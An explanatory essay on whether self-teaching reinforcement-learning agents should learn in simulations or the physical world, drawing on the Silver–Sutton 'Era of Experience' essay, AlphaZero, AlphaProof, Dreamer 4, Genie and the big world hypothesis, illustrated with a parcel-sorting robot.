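# Simulation or the physical world: where should an autonomous learning agent explore?

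## What counts as the environment of a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, observes what follows, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. The agent's environment is everything outside it that its actions affect and that its observations come from.

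Large language models get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. An agent that learns by reinforcement can do without such text, but it needs an environment to act in. For decades that environment was usually a game. Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in backgammon, Go, chess and the video game StarCraft II, where a computer runs the game and keeps score. Some researchers now want to build agents that learn for years with little or no human data and discover things no person knows, but their proposals often don't make clear where the agents would learn. They could learn in a simulation, which is an environment that a program computes, in a laboratory, or in the wider world, and their mistakes would have very different consequences in each.

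### The loop of observation, action and reward

For example, a robot arm might sort parcels that arrive on a belt under a camera, dropping each into one of four chutes according to the region on its label. At each step t, the program that controls the arm receives an observation o(t), made up of the camera image and the force on the gripper, and chooses an action a(t), such as gripping a box at a certain point. The environment then returns a reward r(t+1) and a new observation o(t+1), and the loop repeats. NVIDIA, whose chips run much of this kind of training, describes the loop as acting, observing, scoring and updating, and notes that the agent generates its own data.

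Suppose the engineers set the reward at +1 for a parcel in the right chute, −1 for a parcel in the wrong one and −5 for a crushed parcel. The rule by which the program chooses actions from what it has observed is its policy, and learning means changing the policy so that it earns more reward over time. The usual measure of reward over time is a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

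Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes two steps after the next one is multiplied by 0.81. The sum includes later rewards because actions have delayed effects. A long box dropped at a bad angle earns +1 immediately but jams the chute ten parcels later. An agent that counted only the next reward would have no reason to avoid the jam.

The arm also has to try actions whose results are uncertain, which researchers call exploration. If it always grips in the middle, it may earn a decent score indefinitely but never learn that soft bags hold better by a corner. Some experiments will crush the parcel, which matters only if the parcel is real.

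By convention, the agent is only the part of the robot that chooses actions, here the control program. The arm, its motors and its rubber suction cup belong to the environment, because the program cannot decide how they behave and has to learn it. Wear on the suction cup is therefore a change in the environment.

### What the agent can and cannot observe

In the simplest version of the theory, the agent observes the complete state of its environment, which is everything that affects what will happen next. Chess comes close, because the board and a few facts such as whose turn it is determine which moves are possible and what each would lead to. Theorists call such a problem a Markov decision process, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action. An agent that observes the state therefore gains nothing by remembering the past.

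The parcel robot observes only part of the state, because its camera shows the top of a box but not what is inside or underneath. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives only clues to the state and has to combine them. Suppose that one parcel in five contains glass, and that parcels with glass rattle 60% of the time when lifted, while others rattle 10% of the time. If a parcel rattles, Bayes' rule raises the probability of glass from 0.2 to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.1. A sensible policy would gently lower a parcel that rattles and drop one that doesn't, even if the two look identical to the camera.

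Partial observation therefore gives the agent a use for memory, since the rattle may come several steps before the moment of release. It also makes some actions worth taking purely for information. A light shake takes a second and earns no reward of its own, but it gives the agent information about that box. This differs from exploration, which is how the agent learns that glass rattles in the first place.

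Even a simple environment can hide information. Poker has fixed rules and a fixed deck, but each player sees only some of the cards. In a simulation, engineers can choose whether to reveal hidden information to the agent during training. The program that runs a simulated depot stores the weight and contents of every parcel, whereas no such record exists for a real depot.

### Three questions inside one word

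When someone says that an agent will "learn from its environment", the phrase leaves at least three things open.

One distinction is whether the environment is computed or physical. In a computed environment, code determines each new observation, and only what the code allows can happen. In a physical environment, observations come from things like cardboard, motors and air, even if nobody understands them well enough to describe them.

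An environment can also be bounded or open, which depends less on its size than on what the agent can affect and what can affect the agent. A fence around a robot arm limits both what the arm can hit and what can wander into its path. If the robot also has a live network connection, its environment is physically bounded but still open through the software, which can exchange data with systems outside the fence.

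Finally, environments differ in whether anyone can reset them, that is, return them to a starting state so that a trial can be repeated. A simulation is usually easy to reset exactly. The engineers save the state of the program, let the arm try one grip, restore the saved state and let it try another on the same parcel at the same instant, so any difference in the result comes from the grip. A worker can put a real parcel back on the belt after the arm drops it, but one corner is now softer. If the parcel has already left on a van, nobody can reset it.

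These questions often have the same answer in practice, which may be why people conflate them. Computed environments tend to be bounded and easy to reset, while physical ones tend to be harder to bound and reset. But the answers can differ, as in an online game against human opponents. The game is computed, and its operator can restart a match at any time, but the opponents will remember the previous one.

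### The parcel robot in four settings

Four kinds of setting come up again and again in the debate over where agents should learn.

| Setting | The parcel robot's version | Computed or physical | Bounded or open | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | A sorting puzzle with ten parcels and four chutes | Computed | Bounded, with fixed rules and a fixed set of situations | Exact |
| Generated simulation | A virtual depot that changes with every trial | Computed | Bounded, with a continuing supply of new situations | Exact |
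| Bounded part of the real world | A fenced cell with a real arm and 200 test parcels | Physical | Bounded by the fence and by an unplugged network cable | Approximate, and it takes labour |
| Open world | A working depot | Physical, with digital connections | Open | None |

In the closed world, there are 4¹⁰ ways to assign ten parcels to four chutes, a little over a million, and a computer can list them all. The score is exact, and because the rules never change, the best policy today will still be the best next year. The agent learns to solve this puzzle but learns nothing about gripping parcels, which the puzzle leaves out.

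A generated simulation replaces the fixed list with a program that draws new weights, shapes and surfaces for the parcels in each trial, and perhaps a new layout for the depot. Engineers may write that program by hand or train it on recordings of real depots. Either way, it can produce more situations than anyone could count, but all of them combine properties that the program represents. If it has no variable for damp, the arm will never encounter damp cardboard in the simulation.

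Computation also changes the pace. A real arm that takes six seconds per parcel handles 14,400 in a day of continuous work. A thousand simulated arms, each running at ten times normal speed, would get through the same number in under nine seconds. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic; real simulators vary a great deal.)

In the fenced cell, the arm again takes six seconds per parcel, but if the roof leaks, the agent encounters wet cardboard without anyone having had to think of it in advance. The engineers still decide much of what the agent can encounter, since they chose the 200 parcels and keep people outside the fence. They also need a scanner under each chute because a program no longer tracks where every parcel went. A mistake can destroy a parcel or, in worse cases, a gripper.

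The working depot contains everything the engineers left out of the cell, including people who react to the robot. If drivers notice that the arm struggles with cardboard tubes, they may start setting the tubes aside, which changes the parcels the agent learns from. The mix of goods also changes in December, and a new client may print its labels on the side. These changes are a reason for continual learning, in which the agent never stops learning, rather than training for a period and then following a fixed policy. The reward is also harder to determine, because a parcel can go into the right chute and still reach the customer broken, and the complaint may arrive two weeks later or not at all. A mistake can now hurt someone, for instance when a box of medicine goes to the wrong city.

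The live internet also belongs in this last group. Suppose the depot uses a second agent, without an arm, which books vans, emails customers and changes delivery slots on partner firms' websites. Its observations and actions are all digital, but it is acting in the open world because other companies own the websites, real people read the emails, and nobody can reset the environment to an earlier state. If the engineers copied the same websites to an isolated server and used programs to play the customers, the agent would be in a simulation, even if every page looked the same.

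AI companies build such copies. In a job advertisement for a simulation engineer, OpenAI describes a platform that trains and evaluates its language models in simulated environments that mimic the setting of their later use as closely as possible. The things to imitate include tools, timing, data sources and "humans in the loop". The inclusion of humans suggests that much of a digital workplace lies outside the computer.

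### What "the real world" means in the Era of Experience

The best-known recent case for agents that teach themselves is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and co-wrote its standard textbook. They argue that learning from human data is approaching a limit in mathematics, coding and science. They say developers have used up most of the data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will have, and that the data does not include discoveries no human has made. They conclude that progress needs a source of data that improves as the agent does, such as the agent's own experience.

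Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof system that checks each step mechanically. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton expect the agents of the new era to live in one long stream of experience instead of a chatbot's short conversations, so that a parcel robot would carry what it learned in March into the following winter. The agents would also act through many channels besides dialogue. Their rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they come from the consequences of an action. If the reward is a count of parcels that arrive unbroken, the robot can discover better throws that an engineer would not recognize as better. It could never discover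 them if the engineer scored each plan before the throw, which the essay calls prejudging.

The essay also addresses the worry that one fixed measurement makes a poor goal. A neural network could combine many measurements into a single reward based on what a user asks for, and the combination could then be adjusted according to how satisfied the user is. If the depot manager asked for fewer complaints, the network would weigh breakages against delays, and the manager would correct it when it got the balance wrong. Finally, the agents would plan with a world model, a learned program that predicts the results of an action.

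Silver and Sutton write that agents "will act autonomously in the real world", and they imagine a scientific agent that operates a telescope or controls a robotic arm in a laboratory. They hold that an agent has to test inherited ideas against reality to get beyond them. In their history of the field, an "era of simulation" produced programs that mastered tasks from backgammon to data-centre cooling but did not move from simulation to reality.

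Other passages in the essay imply that computed environments also count as sources of experience. AlphaProof's proof system, for example, is bounded software that anyone can reset, and it differs from a board game mainly in that the supply of theorems never runs out. The essay also describes an agent that looks for stronger materials and gets its reward from a materials simulator.

Much of the tension comes from how the essay defines its terms. It equates simulation with "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" and reality with open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. These definitions separate problems by how bounded they are and how clear their rewards are, which does not settle whether the environment should be computed or physical. A generated simulation with endless new situations and several competing goals would fall between the two definitions, and the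 essay does not say which side it belongs on.

Journalists have accordingly read the essay in different ways. VentureBeat took it to be about agents on the live web and advised developers to build interfaces for them. The Decoder treated world models as central to the essay's vision and described them as simulations. That description is fair but incomplete, because a world model in the essay's sense is part of the agent. Before gripping a box, the parcel robot might use its world model to predict whether the box will tip. It then grips the box, which is in its environment, and the result corrects the prediction. The model would be the environment only if engineers trained the robot entirely inside it.

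### The plans of Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each since started a company, and on the matter of simulation the two companies have taken different directions.

Silver's company is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (2026) that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round in European history. The company wants to build what it calls a superlearner. Its joint announcement with Google Cloud (2026) describes this as a system that would learn everything it knows by acting and observing the results, from basic control of movement to major scientific ideas, without relying on human data. The announcement does not specify the environment in which the system would learn.

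Silver was more specific in an interview with Wired in April 2026, saying the company would place its agents inside simulations. The Next Web's *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (2026) also describes the plan as agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds. The company's backers are less precise, but their wording mostly fits this account. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, write of an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it", and Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) mentions "engineering environments" without explaining the term. The job board Fast AI Jobs lists an opening at the company for a member of technical staff in "Simulated Universes", which is weak evidence on its own but consistent with the other sources.

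It is much less clear how rich these worlds would be and how closely they would resemble ours. According to the joint announcement, the superlearner is expected to rediscover language, among other things, and an agent with no human data would presumably need other agents to talk to. Silver is known for results in games and mathematics, but his illustrations of learning do not always suggest a computer. In a talk reported by Physics World, he showed a sped-up film of a baby crawling around a room and picking up toys, as a different perspective on how a system might learn.

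Sutton left the company Keen in July 2026, and he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab. They aim to build an agent that learns continually from its own experience and that will eventually have a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and run on 20 watts. In an interview for Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said, "The world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is microscopic." His examples included the wear in a robot's motors and the thoughts of the people in the room. The founders' view of simulation rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, the claim that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it.

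Oak Lab's position does not require the agent to have a body, however. When asked what a machine that learns from experience would look like, Sutton said it could be a robot, but it could also live entirely on the internet, for example routing packets of data and getting better at it over time. Sutton and Javed insist that the experience be real, and experience on a live network meets that requirement.

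They do not reject simulators altogether, either. When the interviewers raised self-driving cars, many of which learn largely in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and to fix it each time real driving exposed a fault. He would rather leave that work to the agent, which can learn a model of the world from its own experience, plan with it, and correct it when a prediction fails. In the parcel depot, a robot that had learned its own model could start correcting it after the first wet box slipped from its grip, whereas the engineers' simulator would omit damp cardboard until an engineer noticed the problem.

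## How much can an agent learn in a world built for it?

Agents that practised entirely inside a computer have learned things that no person knew. The clearest examples come from closed worlds such as chess, and Silver worked on several of these agents before he founded Ineffable Intelligence. It is less clear whether agents can keep learning this way in larger worlds that a program generates as they explore.

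### How AlphaZero makes its own opponents

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a board position s and returns a list p, which assigns a probability to every possible move, and a number v, which estimates the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The network starts with random parameters, so at first both outputs are useless.

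*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero improves. Before every move, AlphaZero runs a search that simulates many continuations from the current position. The search favours moves that have a high probability in p and lead to positions with a high v, but it also favours rarely tried moves, which is a form of exploration. AlphaZero counts how often the search chose each move, turns the counts into a new set of probabilities, π, and picks its actual move from π. Because π takes the simulated continuations into account, it is usually a better guide than p.

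Suppose p gives three moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and v is 0.1, a slight advantage. In 100 simulated continuations B keeps leading to good positions, so the search tries A 20 times, B 70 times and C 10 times, which makes π 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. AlphaZero plays B and eventually wins, so the result z is +1. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a) + c·‖θ‖²

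The squared term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and it shrinks if the network rates the position more highly. The sum over moves, including its minus sign, is about 1.14 and shrinks as p moves towards π, so the network learns to suggest B even without a search. (The remaining term only discourages very large parameters.) The next search starts from these improved suggestions and can find still better moves, which the network then learns from.

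In self-play, the same network chooses the moves for both sides, so the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. A beginner that faced a champion would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better, while an opponent that never improved would soon be too easy. Self-play avoids both problems without anyone having to supply a series of stronger opponents. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, still tested each new network against the best previous one and replaced it only if the new network won more than 55% of the games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always plays against its latest version.

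DeepMind compared AlphaZero with Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs that relied on human expertise and years of hand-tuning. It also compared AlphaZero with two versions of its own Go program, including AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol.

| Game | Program it overtook in training | 100-game match after training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
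| Shogi | Elmo, after less than 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

The times are short because 5,000 specialised chips generated games in parallel. The chess training took about nine hours and 44 million games, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). Two people playing one-hour games without a break would need about 5,000 years to play as many. During training, AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve openings that people play most often, without having seen a human game. When playing, it examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

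What it learned in one game did not carry over to another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network that has learned chess can't play Go well. The method is general, but its search requires an environment where the result of each move can be computed exactly. A chess program can compute those results, but nobody can give the parcel robot an exact prediction of what a sagging cardboard box will do next.

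### Why a proof checker is a special case

AlphaProof applies the same algorithm to mathematics. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In board game terms, the position is the statement still to prove, a move is a step in the proof, and a win is a complete proof that Lean accepts.

Mathematics has no opponent that gets stronger, so the difficulty has to come from the supply of problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes training a version of the Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one by searching over possible steps. Every proof that Lean verified became training data for AlphaProof's own language model, which could then solve harder problems.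 The translations didn't have to be faithful, because even a garbled problem was a definite statement, and Lean could check a proof or disproof of it.

AlphaProof produced about a thousand formal proofs for each human proof it started from. It kept learning during the Olympiad. When it was stuck on a problem, it generated variations of it, proved what it could and trained on the results until it found a full solution.

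AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Their score is only loosely comparable with the contestants' scores, because some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

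A simulated depot can differ from the real depot it represents, but Lean doesn't represent anything outside itself. A formal proof is correct if every step follows from the rules of the formal system, which is exactly what Lean checks. Barring a bug in the checker, a proof that passes during training is correct, so AlphaProof loses nothing by staying inside the computer. The same is true of chess, since a checkmate on a computer is a real checkmate. The materials simulator that Silver and Sutton mention as a source of reward is more like the depot. Its prediction that an alloy will be strong could be wrong, so someone still has to make the alloy and test it.

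Even in mathematics, Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended question, which is presumably why people translated the Olympiad problems by hand. It also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving.

Computer checking has since supported much larger results. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The language models behind such work, like AlphaProof's, learned from human writing before they learned from any checker. The proof also rests on earlier human work, and an expert committee complained that this work had not received proper credit (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

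### Tasks that get harder as the agent improves

Chess doesn't become more complex as an agent gets better at it. Silver and Sutton refer to a hypothesis that pursuing a single reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal in a complex environment can require many skills. If that is right, how much an agent learns depends heavily on how complex its environment is, and the agent needs a continuing source of complexity.

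POET, a system from 2019, trained a population of agents, each on its own simulated terrain, which changed over the course of training. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, explain that an algorithm made small random changes to the terrains and looked for challenging ones on which some agents did much better than others. Terrains that all the agents could cross, or that none could, were of no use. Because each change was small, an agent that had mastered the old terrain had a fair chance on the new one.

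POET also occasionally moved agents between terrains, which proved important. After billions of steps, some agents could cross terrains that no agent had learned to cross by practising on them directly. They had learned the necessary skills on other terrains that nobody would have chosen as preparation.

Google DeepMind's XLand started from a fixed collection of tasks. Its second version is a three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, each of which combines a layout with a game to play in it. The training program prioritizes the tasks from which the agent, called AdA, can currently learn most, so the tasks get harder as AdA improves. AdA gradually learned to handle tasks it had never trained on, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries, and adapted about as well as people do.

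Both systems limit how much an agent can learn. POET can't produce anything new once its agents can cross every terrain that its settings describe. AdA's abilities began to level off after about a month of training, probably because most of the remaining tasks no longer required anything new. It can't have run out of tasks, since 25 billion of them would take almost 800 years at one per second. A larger network and a larger collection of tasks each gave AdA a wider range of abilities, which suggests that the limit can be raised, but only with a richer world and a more capable agent.

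### Worlds learned from video

Engineers wrote the rules of XLand by hand. More recently, researchers have trained world models on recordings and used them as environments. Such a model takes the latest video frames and an action, such as a key press, and predicts the next frame. It then adds this frame to its input and predicts another, so a person or an agent can move around in a place that nobody designed.

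In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used a world model to build Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to reach a diamond, because they first have to make a series of tools. The researchers had 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' actions.

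The researchers first trained the world model to predict the video. Then they extended it to also imitate the players and estimate the reward for 20 tasks. Finally, the agent practised inside the model. It started from a moment in the recordings and chose actions, and the model supplied the consequences and the reward.

The researchers then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the actual game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron one in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. A comparison agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the recorded players made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time and never found a diamond. Practice in the model therefore helped Dreamer 4 do better than imitation alone, and the gain was largest at the hardest stages. However, the researchers prompted it through the intermediate tasks in a fixed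 order, so it did not work out the route to diamonds by itself.

An earlier Dreamer learned without human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy of it discovered diamonds within 100 million steps in the game itself. If each step was one of the game's 20 updates per second, that is about 58 days of play. Dreamer 4 replaced this experience with recordings of about 106 days of human play. Learning from recordings makes sense when an untrained agent could do damage, as a real robot could.

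To test how accurate the learned world was, the researchers asked a person to attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall and riding a boat. The person could complete 14, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. However, Dreamer 4's model takes into account only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes become unclear or turn into something else. On a single high-end chip, it produces 21 frames a second, hardly more than the game's own 20, so any time saved has to come from running many copies.

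Dreamer 4's model covers one game, but Google DeepMind's Genie models, which learn from a wide variety of video, generate an interactive scene from almost any written description. Genie 3, from 2025, did this at 24 frames a second, according to *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. This range came with less precision. Hafner and colleagues note that Genie 3 offered only camera movements and one general button for interacting with things, and that it struggled with the exact physics of objects.

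Genie 4 followed in October 2026. It adds sound, more realistic movement and collisions, and a Gemini model that breaks a requested event into steps, monitors the scene and keeps the steps on track. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page doesn't state how much video the model was trained on, but it does report that objects can drift or change, especially in longer sessions, and that interactions among several independent agents remain a research problem.

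Reports differ on how long these worlds last. The Decoder wrote that Genie 3's stayed consistent for several minutes and that the model drew on details from up to a minute earlier. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) gives a limit of two minutes for Genie 4 and calls that double Genie 3's. Google DeepMind's page on Genie 4 mentions around a minute of continuous interaction. These figures may refer to different things, such as memory, visual consistency and session length, but the longest is only several minutes.

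That is too short for many of the consequences an agent needs to learn about. In the parcel depot, a badly dropped box would cause a jam after a minute, just as a Genie 4 session might be ending. In a model with Dreamer 4's memory, the box would drop out of memory before the arm had sorted two more parcels. Dreamer 4 learns to estimate rewards beyond the stretch it simulates, which helps when the recordings contain similar cases. But the model can't simulate the jam if it no longer has a trace of the box.

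Google DeepMind wants to use Genie's worlds to train agents such as SIMA 2, which plays video games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that the agent began as a Gemini model and then trained in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. Most of the data were recordings of people playing. After imitating them, the agent practised by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. In the environments it had trained in, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players, although it lagged in combat and in gathering resources.

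The team also placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3 and found that it could carry out instructions there. This evidence is weaker, because they relied on observation and did not measure a success rate. They then built a loop in which one Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them and another model scored the attempts. SIMA 2 learned new skills in unfamiliar worlds this way, with no further human demonstrations. The scoring is the weak point compared with AlphaProof, because a model that scores videos may accept an attempt that only looks successful, whereas Lean rejects a false proof however convincing it looks.

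### A definition of open-endedness

The SIMA Team sees this loop as a hint of agents that could "learn forever in an infinite expanse" of generated environments, and Google DeepMind calls Genie 4 "an infinite playground for robotics simulations". But an infinite supply of scenes doesn't guarantee an infinite amount to learn, and Hughes and colleagues offer a definition that distinguishes the two.

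They call a system open-ended, from the point of view of a particular observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. These things, or artifacts, could be designs, environments or an agent's successive skills. The observer has studied the artifacts up to time t and tries to predict the one at a later time T. Its error is ℓ(t, T), and E stands for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a still later T′ with

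E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that, for an observer who stops studying, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if, for every T and any two earlier times t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that studying a longer history always makes the prediction better.

An engineer who has studied the first 100 designs from a program that designs parcel depots might predict design 200 with an error of 3 and design 300 with an error of 5. After studying 50 more, the engineer might predict design 200 with an error of 2. The program is open-ended for that engineer as long as later designs remain harder to predict and further study keeps reducing the error. A television showing random static isn't open-ended, even though no two of its pictures are alike, because a viewer who has learned that the picture is random has nothing more to learn. Repeatedly switching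 the television to unrelated kinds of noise would surprise the viewer each time, but it still wouldn't be open-ended, because earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. In one of the paper's examples, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can't understand the designs, an engineering student learns something new from each one, and an alien who already knows all about flight finds nothing new in them. It also depends on how long the observer watches, so Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. They judge AdA to be open-ended for about a month, and POET until its agents can cross every terrain. They base these judgments on argument rather than measured prediction error, so the judgments are somewhat informal.

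The paper's reasoning about language models also applies to Genie, though the paper draws no conclusion about Genie itself. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't stay novel forever to an observer that can model the same data. People can't remember that much, so Genie's worlds may keep surprising them for a long time, but an agent with a large memory and years of training could exhaust the novelty much sooner.

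A stream of prompts might keep the generator producing new things. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model could combine ideas in an open-ended way if some outside measure of validity guided it, and they note that companies retrain their models on new data, so the data are not really fixed. In both cases, the continuing novelty would come at least partly from outside the generator. If a second model wrote all the prompts, it would have the same limitation unless something new reached it as well. SIMA 2's new skills don't show whether it can keep learning indefinitely, since AdA also kept gaining abilities before it levelled off.

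The strongest candidates are therefore narrow worlds with exact rules. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, because it kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. Go is finite, so this can't last forever, but it won't end within a human lifetime. Formal mathematics never runs out of theorems, but they warn that an open-ended system exploring all of it might get lost in obscure ones that nobody cares about.

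### Can a generator produce anything that was not put into it?

A common objection to all generated worlds is that a generator can only recombine what its rules or training data already contain. The virtual depot, for example, had no damp cardboard.

Dreamer 4 provides some direct evidence. When Hafner and colleagues trained the model only on video from the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it poorly predicted scenes in the Nether, a stranger region that looks quite different. Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, had a related fault. After a player placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures that the player had never built. Presumably a few blocks in a row had often become a building in the recordings, so the model continued that pattern instead of following the player's actions.

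But learned worlds can do more than copy their recordings. In another experiment, the researchers included video from all three regions but gave the model the players' actions only for the Overworld. The model still predicted the effects of actions in the Nether and the End, with 76% to 80% of the improvement that complete action data would have brought, depending on the measure. It combined what it had learned about actions in the Overworld with what it had learned about the appearance of the other two regions.

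More generally, simple rules can have consequences nobody has foreseen. The rules of Go are short, and people studied the game for many centuries. Everything AlphaGo discovered followed from those rules, yet it played winning moves that professionals would rarely have considered, and human players have since improved by studying its games. Similarly, every theorem follows from its axioms, but mathematicians still have to find it. Both examples show that recombination can yield new knowledge.

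The reply works because the rules of Go and of Lean are exact, so any consequence an agent finds is true, however surprising. A learned world has only approximate rules, and they tend to be least reliable in the unusual situations where a discovery would be most likely. Dreamer 4's training method allows for this by penalising the agent during practice for departing too far from the recorded players' behaviour, to keep its own behaviour reasonable. The researchers also avoided training the predictions on play selected for success, which would have made the imagined world too optimistic. These precautions make practice safer, but the penalty also discourages the agent from trying anything very new.

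A similar problem is more obvious in Genie 4's demonstrations. One prompt describes a robot arm that dispenses liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. Genie 4 can draw this convincingly, but the sparks appear because the prompt mentions them, not because of any chemistry. In a robotics demonstration, a Gemini model writes a plan and passes its steps to Genie 4 as captions while the scene unfolds. Because Genie 4 is given the plan, it may show the plan working when a real gripper would drop the object.

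An agent in a depot simulated by a learned model might find a throw that lands soft bags in the right chute every time. The throw could be a real discovery, like AlphaGo's unexpected moves, or it could exploit an error in how the model predicts soft bags. Any such error would affect every trial inside the model, so more practice there would not distinguish the two, and the engineers would have to test the throw with a real bag.

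## Is the physical world too large for any agent or simulator to capture?

Javed and Sutton of Oak Lab don't expect a simulator's errors to disappear as computers improve, even if a larger model trained on more recordings makes fewer mistakes about soft bags. They gave their reason, the big world hypothesis, in a 2024 paper.

### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that an agent is often "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" it has to act in (quoted in full in Jeen, 2024, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*). Such an agent can't perceive the complete state of the world or store the best action for every state, so it has to make sound decisions from a limited understanding. The claim covers many problems but not all, so a small closed world is not a counterexample.

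Before the idea had a name, *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton's twelve-step research programme, aimed at long-lived agents that interact with "a vastly more complex world".

If a depot holds 1,000 parcels and each can be in any of 100 places, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements. Oak Lab's planned agent, with a trillion (10¹²) parameters, could not store a separate answer for each one. It would have to treat many different arrangements as if they were alike, and sometimes the differences between them would matter.

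Javed and Sutton argue that more computing power won't solve the problem, because it also makes the world more complex. One reason is that better computers come with better sensors. Jeen notes that a smartphone camera can now produce more data in a week than OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on. If the depot installs a camera with ten times as many pixels, a model that predicts the camera's next image must predict ten times as many pixels.

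The other reason is that people use the extra computing power to build more complex agents, which become part of everyone else's environment. A simulator of Go might treat a beginner's moves as almost random, but to simulate a game against AlphaZero, it would need a model of everything AlphaZero has learned. In the interview for Sequoia Capital, Sutton called the hypothesis obvious because a world that contains many other agents must be more complex than any one of them.

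The argument about sensors seems weaker, because an agent can ignore detail it doesn't need. The parcel robot could shrink the new camera's images to the old size and still sort parcels as well as before. It can't ignore other agents so easily if their decisions affect its reward.

Javed applied the hypothesis to simulators with the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. To train it on synthetic data, someone would have to understand echoes well enough to generate the right data. Data from "50 different universes" would not help if none of them had realistic echoes. The drone could instead fly, listen and learn from the results. The example is strongest against hand-written simulators. Training a model on recordings takes less expertise, but someone still has to record the relevant echoes.

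### Why a small agent should keep learning

An agent that can't learn the whole world can still learn the part it is currently in. Sutton gives this as the underlying reason for continual learning. Because the agent's approximations will be very rough, it should keep adjusting them to its current surroundings, even if they become less accurate elsewhere.

Suppose 100 shops send goods to the parcel depot and each shop sells ten products, for 1,000 products in all. Every product has one best grip, which never changes, but the robot can remember only ten grips. Each truck brings 300 parcels from one randomly chosen shop, with the shop's ten products in mixed order. If the robot remembers the grip, it always succeeds. Otherwise it guesses, succeeds half the time, and then finds out which grip was right.

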